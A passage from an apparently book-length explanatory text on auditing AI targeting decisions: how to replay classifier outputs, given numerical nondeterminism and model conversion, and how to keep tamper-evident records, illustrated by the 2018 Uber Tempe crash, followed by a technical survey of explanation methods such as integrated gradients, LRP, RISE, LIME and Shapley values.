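The crew of the Vincennes classified the aircraft themselves, but in a car crash thirty years later, software did the classifying. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The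 first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
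| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

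The NTSB could explain much of this because engineers had written some of the rules themselves. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds as something that had just appeared. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions when the label changed.

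The timeline does not explain why the software assigned any of its labels, such as "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds or "bicycle" at 2.6, and it lists no scores. Without scores, a reader can't tell whether "vehicle" and "other" were nearly tied while the label alternated or whether each scored clearly higher in turn. A near tie would suggest an object near the border between two classes, while clear leads would suggest that something in the lidar data was changing sharply.

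Uber also gave the investigators a "playback" of the sensor and vehicle data, which shows what the car recorded but does not run the classifier on those data again, as a replay would. The NTSB identified the software version on the car (2018.071.3pl), which anyone attempting a replay would need first. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, without explaining why the classifier chose the label "bicycle".

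### What a replay needs

To replay the score of 0.91 for the invented truck with the gas cylinders, investigators need the converted network file, not just the weights the developers trained. Developers usually convert a network before loading it onto a small computer, and they often round its numbers from 32 bits to 8 so that it runs faster and takes up less memory.

They also need the same versions of the software that ran it. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), a blog post about neural networks on Android devices, notes that auditors of a self-driving car would want to replay its decisions exactly, and that this requires considerable engineering work to track every version of each driver (the program through which other software uses a chip). They need the settings too, including the threshold, the list of classes and the rule for merging overlapping boxes.

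The recorded input has to be the frame after cropping, shrinking and brightness correction. Investigators who have only the original video can repeat those steps, but they then have to show that they used the same methods. A different method of shrinking the picture gives slightly different pixels, which matters for an object as small as the truck.

The record must also cover the tracker, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the system alerts the operator only when a truck's average score over the last 15 frames exceeds 0.80. An investigator who replays a single frame may reproduce its score of 0.91 exactly and still get no alert, because the tracker has no earlier frames to average. Replaying the previous 14 frames as well solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the tracker labelled the truck "rocket launcher" ten minutes earlier and kept the label, or if it confused the truck with another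 vehicle as the two passed. For those cases, the record needs a copy of the tracker's memory from the start of the stored footage, with each object's number, label, position and history.

All of this has to be kept for years after the strike. If two years pass before anyone asks, as at al-Qaim, and the developers release a new model every month, there will be 24 later versions. Keeping them takes little storage. A network with 25 million weights at four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, so all 25 versions take up 2.5 gigabytes. But somebody has to decide to keep them, along with computers that can still run them.

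### Why the same model can give different answers

Suppose investigators replay the decision with the right file and the right frame, but on a different computer, and get 0.9099998 where the log has 0.9100000. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone altered anything.

Computers round after every addition. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and near one hundred million it can represent only multiples of eight. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and the order of the steps decides the result:

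(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and a processor splits that work among circuits that run in parallel. Different processors split it differently, so they add the products in a different order, which can change the rounded result. An image network seldom adds numbers of very unequal size, so the results usually differ only in the last digits.

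Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, ran three small image classifiers on nine computers with the same software version. Each computer reproduced its own output exactly every time, but outputs differed between computers. The nine machines fell into four groups by output for the simplest classifier and six for each of the others. In an intermediate step, the software draws up a plan of the calculation for the machine it is on. When the researchers stored one plan and executed it on three computers, the results were identical. Plans drawn up on different computers could give different results even when executed on the same machine. For these processors, an archived plan would therefore have been more useful to an investigator than a matching computer, though three computers are a small sample.

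A larger study two years later, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023), tested 75 combinations of hardware and included graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that commonly run image networks. The same model and image could produce up to 26 different sets of scores. Ordinary processors again gave identical results on every run, but 39 of the 99 outputs tested on GPUs varied between runs even on the same GPU.

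The outputs can differ because the software may use different methods from run to run to compute a convolution, the operation with which an image network scans a picture for local patterns. These methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Before its first calculation, the software times each available method once on the GPU and picks the fastest for each layer, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change the choice. On one GPU, 33 runs with the same image followed six different sequences of methods and gave four different outputs.

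Developers can set the software to use the same method every time. This makes results repeatable on one GPU, but another type of GPU may not offer that method. Schlögl and colleagues advise researchers to document the hardware in detail and to publish precise intermediate results as reference points. Both would also help after a strike. If the record included the outputs of a few inner layers for the frame that triggered the alert, investigators could see where their replay departs from the original and by how much.

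### Conversion is the bigger problem

The differences considered so far are tiny, but converting a network to 8-bit numbers can cause much larger ones. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four common tools and compared each decision with the original model's. The 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions. Four of the 8-bit conversions of image classifiers kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, but each changed between 2.4 and 4.1 per cent of the decisions on 7,854 images.

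An accuracy test hides these changes because some correct errors and others introduce them. One 8-bit conversion corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The result also depends on the sample of images the converter uses to decide how to round. Two conversions with the same tool but different samples of 256 images gave different results on 3.4 per cent of the test images. Investigators who received the developers' original weights and a description of the conversion could therefore build a network that gives different results from the one in the weapon on a few images in every hundred.

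Rane is a single independent researcher, the paper is a preprint, and the tests used desktop and server hardware instead of the chips in phones or drones. Rane cites some support from Shin (2026), who ran a single 8-bit file on seven classes of hardware. Decisions were the same only where two machines shared low-level code for integer arithmetic. That conflicts with a report, passed on by Schlögl and colleagues, that integer arithmetic removes all deviations. Perhaps it does so only when every machine also follows the same rounding rules.

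Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, ran two language models from identical files on a Mac and on a robotics board. The models chose a drone's next action during a mission, such as continuing a search or returning to base. The same model did better on both machines, but some individual answers differed between the two, and differed again on repetition. The supporting software also differed between the machines, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the chip.

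Language models are harder to replay than classifiers because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed word can alter everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, in a common 16-bit format, answers diverged between types of GPU on 31 to 100 per cent of problems. If a decision-support system used a language model to summarise the target, investigators should not expect to regenerate the same summary on another machine, so they need a record of the text the officer read.

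### When a tiny difference matters

A deviation changes a decision only if it carries the score across the threshold. For a score s and a threshold t, that requires a deviation at least as large as the distance between them:

|deviation| ≥ |s − t|

The truck's score of 0.91 is 0.11 above the threshold. A conference presentation by Schlögl and colleagues gives an idea of how much scores differ between ordinary processors. Two Intel machines gave a picture of a shirt a score of 0.98742348, and an AMD machine gave it 0.98742346, a difference too small to matter. For another picture, the Intel machines gave "shirt" a score of 0.50000011, while the AMD machine preferred "coat", with a score of 0.49999996. These scores differ by only 0.00000015, but the machines chose different labels. A deviation would have to be about 700,000 times larger to bring the truck's score down to the threshold.

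Images so close to the border between two classes are rare unless somebody makes them. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme altered images step by step until two classes were almost tied. Even then, the label changed between machines for only 48 per cent of the altered images with the simplest classifier, and for 12 and 3 per cent with the other two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, report a more alarming case, in which the same model labelled a scan "Abdominal CT Scan" on a single GPU and "Chest X-Ray" on two GPUs working together. Their method also searches for small changes to an image that make the two set-ups disagree, so the high disagreement rates they report measure how often the search succeeds, not how often the set-ups disagree on ordinary images.

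Converting a model to 8-bit can change its top label even on ordinary images. In Rane's typical example, the original model scored "golden retriever" at 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" at 0.12, while the converted model scored "cocker spaniel" at 0.16 and "golden retriever" at 0.12. Shifts of this size would leave the truck at 0.91 above the threshold but could easily move a truck at 0.81 below it.

Changing a model's number format has also moved decisions across thresholds in other fields. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, counted the records whose classification changed at a preset threshold when the same model ran in another format. The same records changed in every repeat run. An investigator with the right machine and format can therefore hope to reproduce a borderline decision exactly. Repeated runs in the wrong format may consistently give the opposite decision,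 which could make the investigator confident in a wrong result.

Alerts are also more likely to be borderline than the final score suggests. Suppose the truck's score rises evenly from 0.74 to 0.91 over two seconds, or 60 frames, as the drone approaches. The score gains about 0.003 per frame, so the first frame above 0.80 is above it by at most 0.003. A replay whose scores are 0.02 too low would raise the alert about seven frames, or a quarter of a second, later. The delay is harmless if the truck stays in view, but if the truck drives behind a building in that time, the replay raises no alert.

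In a sensible replay, investigators would therefore run the stored frames on several machines and report the range of scores. If every run scores the truck between 0.90 and 0.92, the choice of machine doesn't affect the alert. If some runs score it above 0.80 and others below, only a log from the day can show whether the system flagged the truck.

### A minimum record and its size

Such a log would not take up much space. A common input size for detectors is 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. At one byte per value, each frame is 1,228,800 bytes, so 30 frames a second produce about 37 megabytes. A recorder that keeps only the last minute, overwriting older data, needs 2.2 gigabytes for these frames.

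The other sizes in the table assume 25 million weights, up to 100 boxes per frame with scores for 20 classes, 50 tracked objects, and a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel camera. A real system's figures would differ somewhat.

| What to keep | What it allows | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Converted model file and execution plan | Running the same network | 25 to 100 MB, once per version |
| Software and driver versions, hardware type, threshold, class list | Running it in the same way | A few kilobytes |
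| Every frame as the network received it, for one minute | Replay and tests on altered frames | 2.2 GB |
| One full camera frame per second, for the same minute | Checking what preprocessing removed | 370 MB |
| All scores and box positions, unrounded | Checking the replay against the original | 17 MB |
| The tracker's memory at every frame | Reproducing the alert as well as the score | 18 MB |
| What the operator saw, selected and approved, with times | Establishing the human part | From kilobytes to tens of megabytes |

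The total comes to less than 3 gigabytes, and an ordinary 32-gigabyte memory card would hold ten such minutes. Storage is no excuse for lacking this record, at least on a ground station or a large drone. (The versions in the second row are only a list. Somebody also has to keep the programs themselves, which may take up several gigabytes but only once for a whole fleet.)

Ordinary video compression at 5 megabits a second would shrink a minute of frames from 2.2 gigabytes to about 38 megabytes. But it changes pixels, so a network that scored the original frame 0.81 may score the compressed one 0.78. One compromise would be to keep exact frames for a few seconds around the alert and compressed video for the rest.

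Which minute the recorder saves matters more than the compression. In the example, the missile arrives some minutes after the alert, so a recorder that saved only the last minute before impact would capture the truck but miss the frame that made the system flag it. With a decision-support system, the alert and the operator's approval should each trigger the recorder to save the preceding minute. For an autonomous weapon that picks its target in the final approach, the last minute before impact may be enough.

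### Keeping the record honest

The people who hold the record may have reasons to alter it. Uber supplied both the data and the playback to the NTSB, and nothing suggests that it altered either, but an armed force accused of killing civilians would need more than its reputation to show that it had not altered the record.

Engineers can make later changes detectable with a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. With a good hash function, changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The recorder calculates each frame's hash from the frame together with the previous hash:

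hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, frameₙ)

If someone edits frame 900 of 1,800, the stored hashes for that frame and every later one no longer match. A forger who controls the whole recorder could recalculate those hashes. To prevent this, the recorder sends its latest hash at intervals to somebody the forger doesn't control, such as an inspector-general or a court. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the picture, so even a secretive military could hand it over.

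Hashing makes tampering with a record detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the record is true. A recorder that received false images would hash them like any others, and if an operator switched it off before the strike, the record would be intact but would not include the strike. Hashes also don't stop anyone from destroying a file, though they do show that it existed.

The rounding differences that complicate replay may also help to expose a forged log. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme used them to infer which kind of processor had produced a set of scores, provided they knew the model and the image. In the later study, Schlögl and colleagues found that each GPU platform they tested produced unique scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. If somebody invented a log on an office computer after the event, the last digits of its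 scores might not match what the drone's processor would produce. The check works only if the log keeps all the digits, which is one reason not to round the score to 0.91. A forger with the same type of drone computer could still defeat it.

### A drone that sends nothing back

An expendable drone like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia is a much harder case. The explosion can destroy the record on board, and the drone may transmit nothing in flight because a radio signal would help the defenders find it. Airliners carry armoured recorders that survive a violent crash and an hour of intense fire, but these weigh several kilograms, which might be as much as the warhead of a small drone.

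However, most of what is needed to replay the decision exists before take-off. Copies of the model file, software, threshold, list of classes and programmed destination can stay at the launch site, with a hash to prove which versions were on board. For Zaporizhzhia, these copies would at least show whether propane tanks were on the list of classes.

The frames from the final approach are the ones at risk of being lost. A memory chip may survive by luck, since Ukrainian officials have recovered readable computers from Russian drones. The drone could also end its radio silence in the last second, when detection can no longer do the attacker much harm. A complete input frame is 1.2 megabytes, which is a lot to send in that time over a poor link. A colour cut-out of the truck alone, 80 by 25 pixels, is only 6,000 bytes, and its label and score add almost nothing. Jamming or distance could still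 block the message, and the cut-out would omit the dirt road that raised the truck's score, but it would at least show which object the weapon had selected.

Armies may object that the enemy would get hold of any record that survived. Encryption partly addresses this, because the drone can lock each frame with a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it, while the key that unlocks the frames stays at home. Whoever finds the wreck then cannot read the frames, but an outside investigator cannot read them either unless the side that launched the drone cooperates. The record's usefulness to an investigator therefore depends on how strongly that side is obliged to unlock it.

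### Who has to keep such records?

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a general duty to equip robots and autonomous systems with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the machine's relevant internal states. (The "black box" in their title is this recorder, not an opaque system.) A dashboard camera would not record the internal states, which for the truck would include the scores and the tracker's memory. Such a recorder would have captured the alternating labels in Tempe, but its data, like Uber's, would not have explained them.

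Existing rules for cars require much less. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a data storage system that records when the automation was switched on or off, when it issued a request for the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Separate event data recorders store data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. An investigator can use these data to establish whether the person or the machine was driving, but cannot replay the perception software, because the regulation does not require the camera frames to be stored. The NTSB had far more detailed data in Tempe because Uber was testing its system and collected them for its own engineers.

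Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article leaves most of the content of these logs open, but it is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Logs for these systems must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The same list, with alerts in place of matches, would be a fair start on a record for a targeting system.

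Article 2 of the same Act, however, excludes AI systems that are put on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Once the duty applies, a European police force that identifies a suspect with face recognition will have to keep the picture that produced the match, but the Act will not require an army to keep the picture from which a system identified a target. National law or an army's own rules may still require it, and armies have a reason to want such records because engineers can't correct a fault they can't reproduce.

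The American geospatial agency that runs Project Maven has taken a small step by adopting a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Airwars quotes its then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, as saying of AI, "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting". If AI is used that widely, an investigator would learn very little about any one product from a notice that appears on nearly all of them. The disclosure would be much more useful with the model's version number and a reference to the stored frame, because an investigator could then start from the strike file, find the model and the frame, and run the detection again. Whitworth's published remarks do not indicate whether the disclosure includes either, or whether it stays attached when an analyst copies a detection into a target file.

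## How do explanation methods for image classifiers work?

Investigators can use an attribution method to find out which parts of the frame produced the invented truck's score of 0.91. The method gives each pixel or region a number for its share of the score and usually displays these numbers as a coloured map over the picture. Investigators can then use counterfactual tests to check what the map suggests.

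*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method rests on assumptions. It traces the differences between methods to a few choices, such as what it means for part of a picture to be "absent" and what the picture is compared with. Two attribution maps of the same decision can therefore differ even when neither is mistaken.

Some methods need the network's weights, while others need only the scores it returns for submitted pictures. An armed force that refused to hand over its network might still let a cleared investigator query it.

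### Following the gradient back to the picture

The calculation that shows developers how to adjust the weights in training can also continue back to the picture, where it gives the change in a class's score for a slight change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these input gradients into a map:

map(pixel) = largest |∂S/∂x| over the pixel's three colour values x

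The map shows which pixels affect the score most when changed slightly. Computing it requires the network's weights, one run of the network and one pass backwards through it. S is the class's raw number, before the software converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw number because the final score can also rise when the numbers for other classes fall. Changing a pixel could raise the truck's 0.91 score for "rocket launcher" by lowering the raw number for "cargo truck", even if the raw number for "rocket launcher" stayed the same. Investigators therefore have to state which number their map explains.

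A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, if six cylinders were more than enough to produce the truck's score, a gradient map might not highlight them.

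Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input (most papers call it a baseline), such as a black image. The software fades the reference into the real picture in small steps and computes the gradient at each one. For a picture x and a reference x′, pixel i receives:

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A pixel's share is its total change from the reference to the picture, multiplied by the average gradient along the way. The shares show how the difference between the picture's score and the reference's score, F(x) − F(x′), divides among the pixels if they all fade in together. The exact shares add up to this difference, so investigators can check the calculation by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

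Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of small grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and sets negative values to zero:

aₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions in grid k

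map = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

The map shows roughly where the layer found patterns that raise the class's score. Computing it takes only one run and part of a backward pass, but the map is coarse. For one common network with 224-pixel images, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. The truck, at 80 by 25 pixels, is five cells wide and less than two high, so Grad-CAM could hardly separate the cylinders from the road beside them. Smoothly enlarging the map to the size of the picture would make it look much more precise than it is. Investigators would also need to keep the negative values to find out whether anything in the picture counted against "rocket launcher".

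All these methods are hard to use on the converted network files that weapons often carry. Once a converter rounds a network's numbers to 8 bits, the output changes in tiny jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. Investigators therefore usually have to compute the gradients on the developers' original 32-bit network. Since conversion can change a few decisions in every hundred, they should first check that both versions give the frame nearly the same score.

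### Relevance methods for vision transformers

Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Each attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses these weights to mix information between tokens. An extra class token often collects the information for the final classification.

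It is tempting to treat the attention weights themselves as the explanation. A method called attention rollout does this, following the steps that *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) sets out. For each layer, it averages the weights into one table A and adds the identity matrix I, because every token also passes through the layer directly. It then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

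R = (A_L + I) × … × (A₂ + I) × (A₁ + I)

The class token's row in R estimates how much information from each patch reached the class token. Computing it requires access to the network's interior but only one run. However, the formula doesn't include the class, so the map is the same for "rocket launcher" and "cargo truck". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a token can also receive high attention without being important for the final class.

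Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant:

sum of relevance in layer l = sum of relevance in layer l + 1 = score

The resulting map shows how much of the score each patch receives under a given set of splitting rules. The rules for older networks often fail in attention layers, where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), it first splits the relevance of a layer's output between the attention weights and the content they mix. It then carries the weights' share back through the step that made them add up to one, and splits that share between the two sets of numbers from which the network computed the weights. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*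 (2026) uses a fast form of LRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so the calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are in use. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) treats some of the quantities behind the attention weights as constants, which kept the total relevance far more stable on its network. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also traces relevance through the numbers that encode each patch's position. That relevance spread over whole animals in the test pictures, while AttnLRP picked out a few patches. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that machine-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so users don't have to rewrite the network.

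Many newer transformers merge neighbouring patches between layers or limit attention to small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for those steps. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five such networks without adding rules, and the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper total. The maps still highlighted the object, so a map that looks right is not enough to show that the calculation worked. The paper's own method, also called HiLRP, divides attention and merging into four types of operation and gives each type one rule. The evidence that it works better comes from its developers, but investigators can use their check with any version of LRP by adding up the relevance and comparing the total with the score.

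### Hiding parts of the picture

The methods in this group need only queries, so investigators can run them on the converted file from the weapon. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the image and watched the output:

drop(patch) = f(picture) − f(picture with the patch covered)

This occlusion test measures how far the score falls when one patch of the image is hidden. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran it as a comparison in *RISE*, using a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, the square takes 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 runs. The result depends heavily on the size of the square. A 64-pixel square would cover most of the truck and some road, while a small one might hide one cylinder and leave enough others for the score to stay high.

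RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many parts at once. It multiplies the picture x by random masks M₁ to M_N, each of which leaves about half of the picture visible, and computes for each pixel:

importance(pixel) ≈ [f(x·M₁)M₁(pixel) + … + f(x·M_N)M_N(pixel)] ÷ (N × average of M)

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's value on the map is essentially the average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Making the map takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network. In one of the original examples, a network reported a cow in a picture of sheep, and the map traced the error to the only black sheep. The masks began as grids of 7 by 7 cells. On a 640-pixel frame, each cell would be about 91 pixels wide, which is more than the length of the truck, so investigators would need a finer grid and more runs.

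A detector produces many boxes, each with its own scores, so the software has to decide which output to follow when it hides part of the frame. D-RISE, from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compares the box under investigation with every box the detector proposes for the masked frame:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class scores × score for containing any object

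If the closest proposal for one masked frame has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.7, the mask's weight is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. D-RISE adds up all the weighted masks to show which regions the detector needs to report this object in this place. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another. At the faster rate, two seconds of video, or 60 frames, would take 70 minutes.

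D-RISE can also start from a box that an investigator draws by hand. If the detector missed a person beside the truck, investigators could draw a box around the person and look for regions whose removal makes a detection more likely. Gradient methods would then have no output to start from. Petsiuk and colleagues also give examples of detectors that relied on things outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis.

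### Fitting a simple rule, and sharing out the score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces the network with a simpler rule that holds only near one picture. Software divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random combinations of them. It then fits a weighted sum g to the network's scores f for these altered pictures z:

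g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, chosen to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z₁ is 1 if the first superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey, and π(z) makes pictures that resemble the original count more in the fit. The weights w define the additive rule that best approximates the network's output on partly hidden versions of this picture. In 2016, computing one explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes.

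*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the choice of segmentation, which defines the regions that LIME can score. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered pictures. In a 640-by-640-pixel frame, 50 superpixels would cover about 8,200 pixels each on average, while the truck covers only 2,000. LIME also can't express a cause that affects the whole picture, such as haze. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple additive rule fits, because there may be no such rule that describes the network faithfully, even for pictures close to the original.

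Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to a model's inputs. For M regions, region i receives:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other regions. It gives the average change in the score when region i appears, if the regions appear one by one in random order. Calculating it requires only queries to the classifier, but an exact result needs a score for every combination of regions. For 20 regions, that is 1,048,576 runs, or about four hours at the faster D-RISE speed. For 50 regions, it is more than a million billion runs. In practice, Kernel SHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

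The score for a partly hidden picture depends on what the software puts in the hidden regions. Sundararajan and Najmi warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results. One common version, called conditional, fills the hidden regions with whatever usually accompanies the visible ones. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), this version can credit a feature the model never uses. If launchers in the data usually stand on dirt roads, a dirt road could receive credit even if the network doesn't use roads. To find out what the network used, investigators should fill the hidden regions without regard to what is still visible.

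### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test shows whether the system would still have raised the alert if one named thing had been different. It needs only queries and costs one run per edit. The truck scored 0.22 without the cylinders and 0.74 on asphalt. Another picture with both changes shows whether the features work separately or together. Suppose it scores 0.12:

interaction = 0.91 − 0.22 − 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.07

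The result is small, so the cylinders have nearly the same effect on either surface, a drop of 0.69 on dirt and 0.62 on asphalt.

It is hard to remove the cylinders from the image without adding something else. Covering them with a grey rectangle puts a new object on the flatbed, and the score may change because the network's training images contained nothing like it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical case in which masking unimportant parts of a scan pushed the model towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the gap with synthetic background. This looks more natural, but the generative model could add a shadow on the flatbed that resembles a tube.

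Investigators can guard against both problems by using several fillings and by making control edits of the same size elsewhere. If a grey patch on empty sand lowers the score by 0.3, a drop of 0.3 when the same patch covers the cylinders is only weak evidence that the cylinders mattered. Investigators can also avoid artificial edits by photographing a similar truck from the same height, with and without cylinders, on dirt and on asphalt. This takes more work, and the new pictures will differ from the recorded frame in light and angle, but it tests the network on images it could have received in use.

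Software can also search for the smallest edit that brings the score below the threshold of 0.80. An unrestricted search may find a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to see. That would show that the network is fragile, but it would not help determine whether the cylinders or the road caused the alert. The search therefore has to be restricted to plausible pictures.

### The tube and the clutter

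A network small enough to work through by hand shows how far the choice of method can change the answer. Suppose it computes a score for "launcher" from two inputs between 0 and 1. "Tube" measures how clearly a tube is visible, and "clutter" measures how rough and littered the ground is:

score = max(0, tube + clutter − 1)

In the picture under investigation, both inputs equal 1, so the score is 1.

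Lowering either input by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01, so the gradient is 1 for each. Setting either input to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, because max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. An occlusion test therefore measures a drop of 1 for the tube and 1 for the clutter. These drops add up to 2, twice the score, so they can't be each input's share of it.

Shapley values start from the reference (0, 0) and average what each input adds to the score over both orders. If the tube appears first, it adds 0 and the clutter then adds 1. In the reverse order, the clutter adds 0 and the tube adds 1, so each input gets one half. Integrated gradients start from the same reference and raise both inputs together. The score stays at 0 until both inputs reach 0.5, and after that the gradient for each input is 1. Each gradient averages one half along the way, so each input again gets one half.

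With the reference (0, 1), a littered field with no tube, the clutter is the same as in the picture, so both methods give it 0. The tube accounts for the entire rise from 0 to 1.

| Method | Reference (tube, clutter) | Tube | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | None | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Hidden input set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
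| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same network and picture, and every number is correct. The numbers differ because each is the answer to a different question. An expert witness could truthfully say that the clutter's contribution was 1, one half or 0, and a court that did not know which question had been asked would learn very little from any of these figures.

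With half of the inputs hidden at random, RISE gives the tube and the clutter one half each. It would also give one quarter to a third input that the network ignores, because the tube and the clutter are both visible in a quarter of the masks, so only differences within a RISE map are meaningful. LIME, with equal weight on all four combinations, gives one half each and a constant of −¼, so its simple rule predicts 0.75 for a picture that scores 1. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that removes this mismatch and makes LIME's values equal to the Shapley values.

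Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree, even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### Choosing and declaring the reference input

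A black image is a common reference, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for object recognition because it scores close to zero and contains no objects. A serious weakness is that any pixel that is black in both the picture and the reference gets a share of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ in their formula is zero. The black mouth of a launch tube would get no credit, however much the network relied on it. In thermal video, black can mean either cold or hot, depending on the operator's camera settings. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* avoids the problem by using each image's average colour instead. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites medical comparisons in which an all-zero reference gave poor results.

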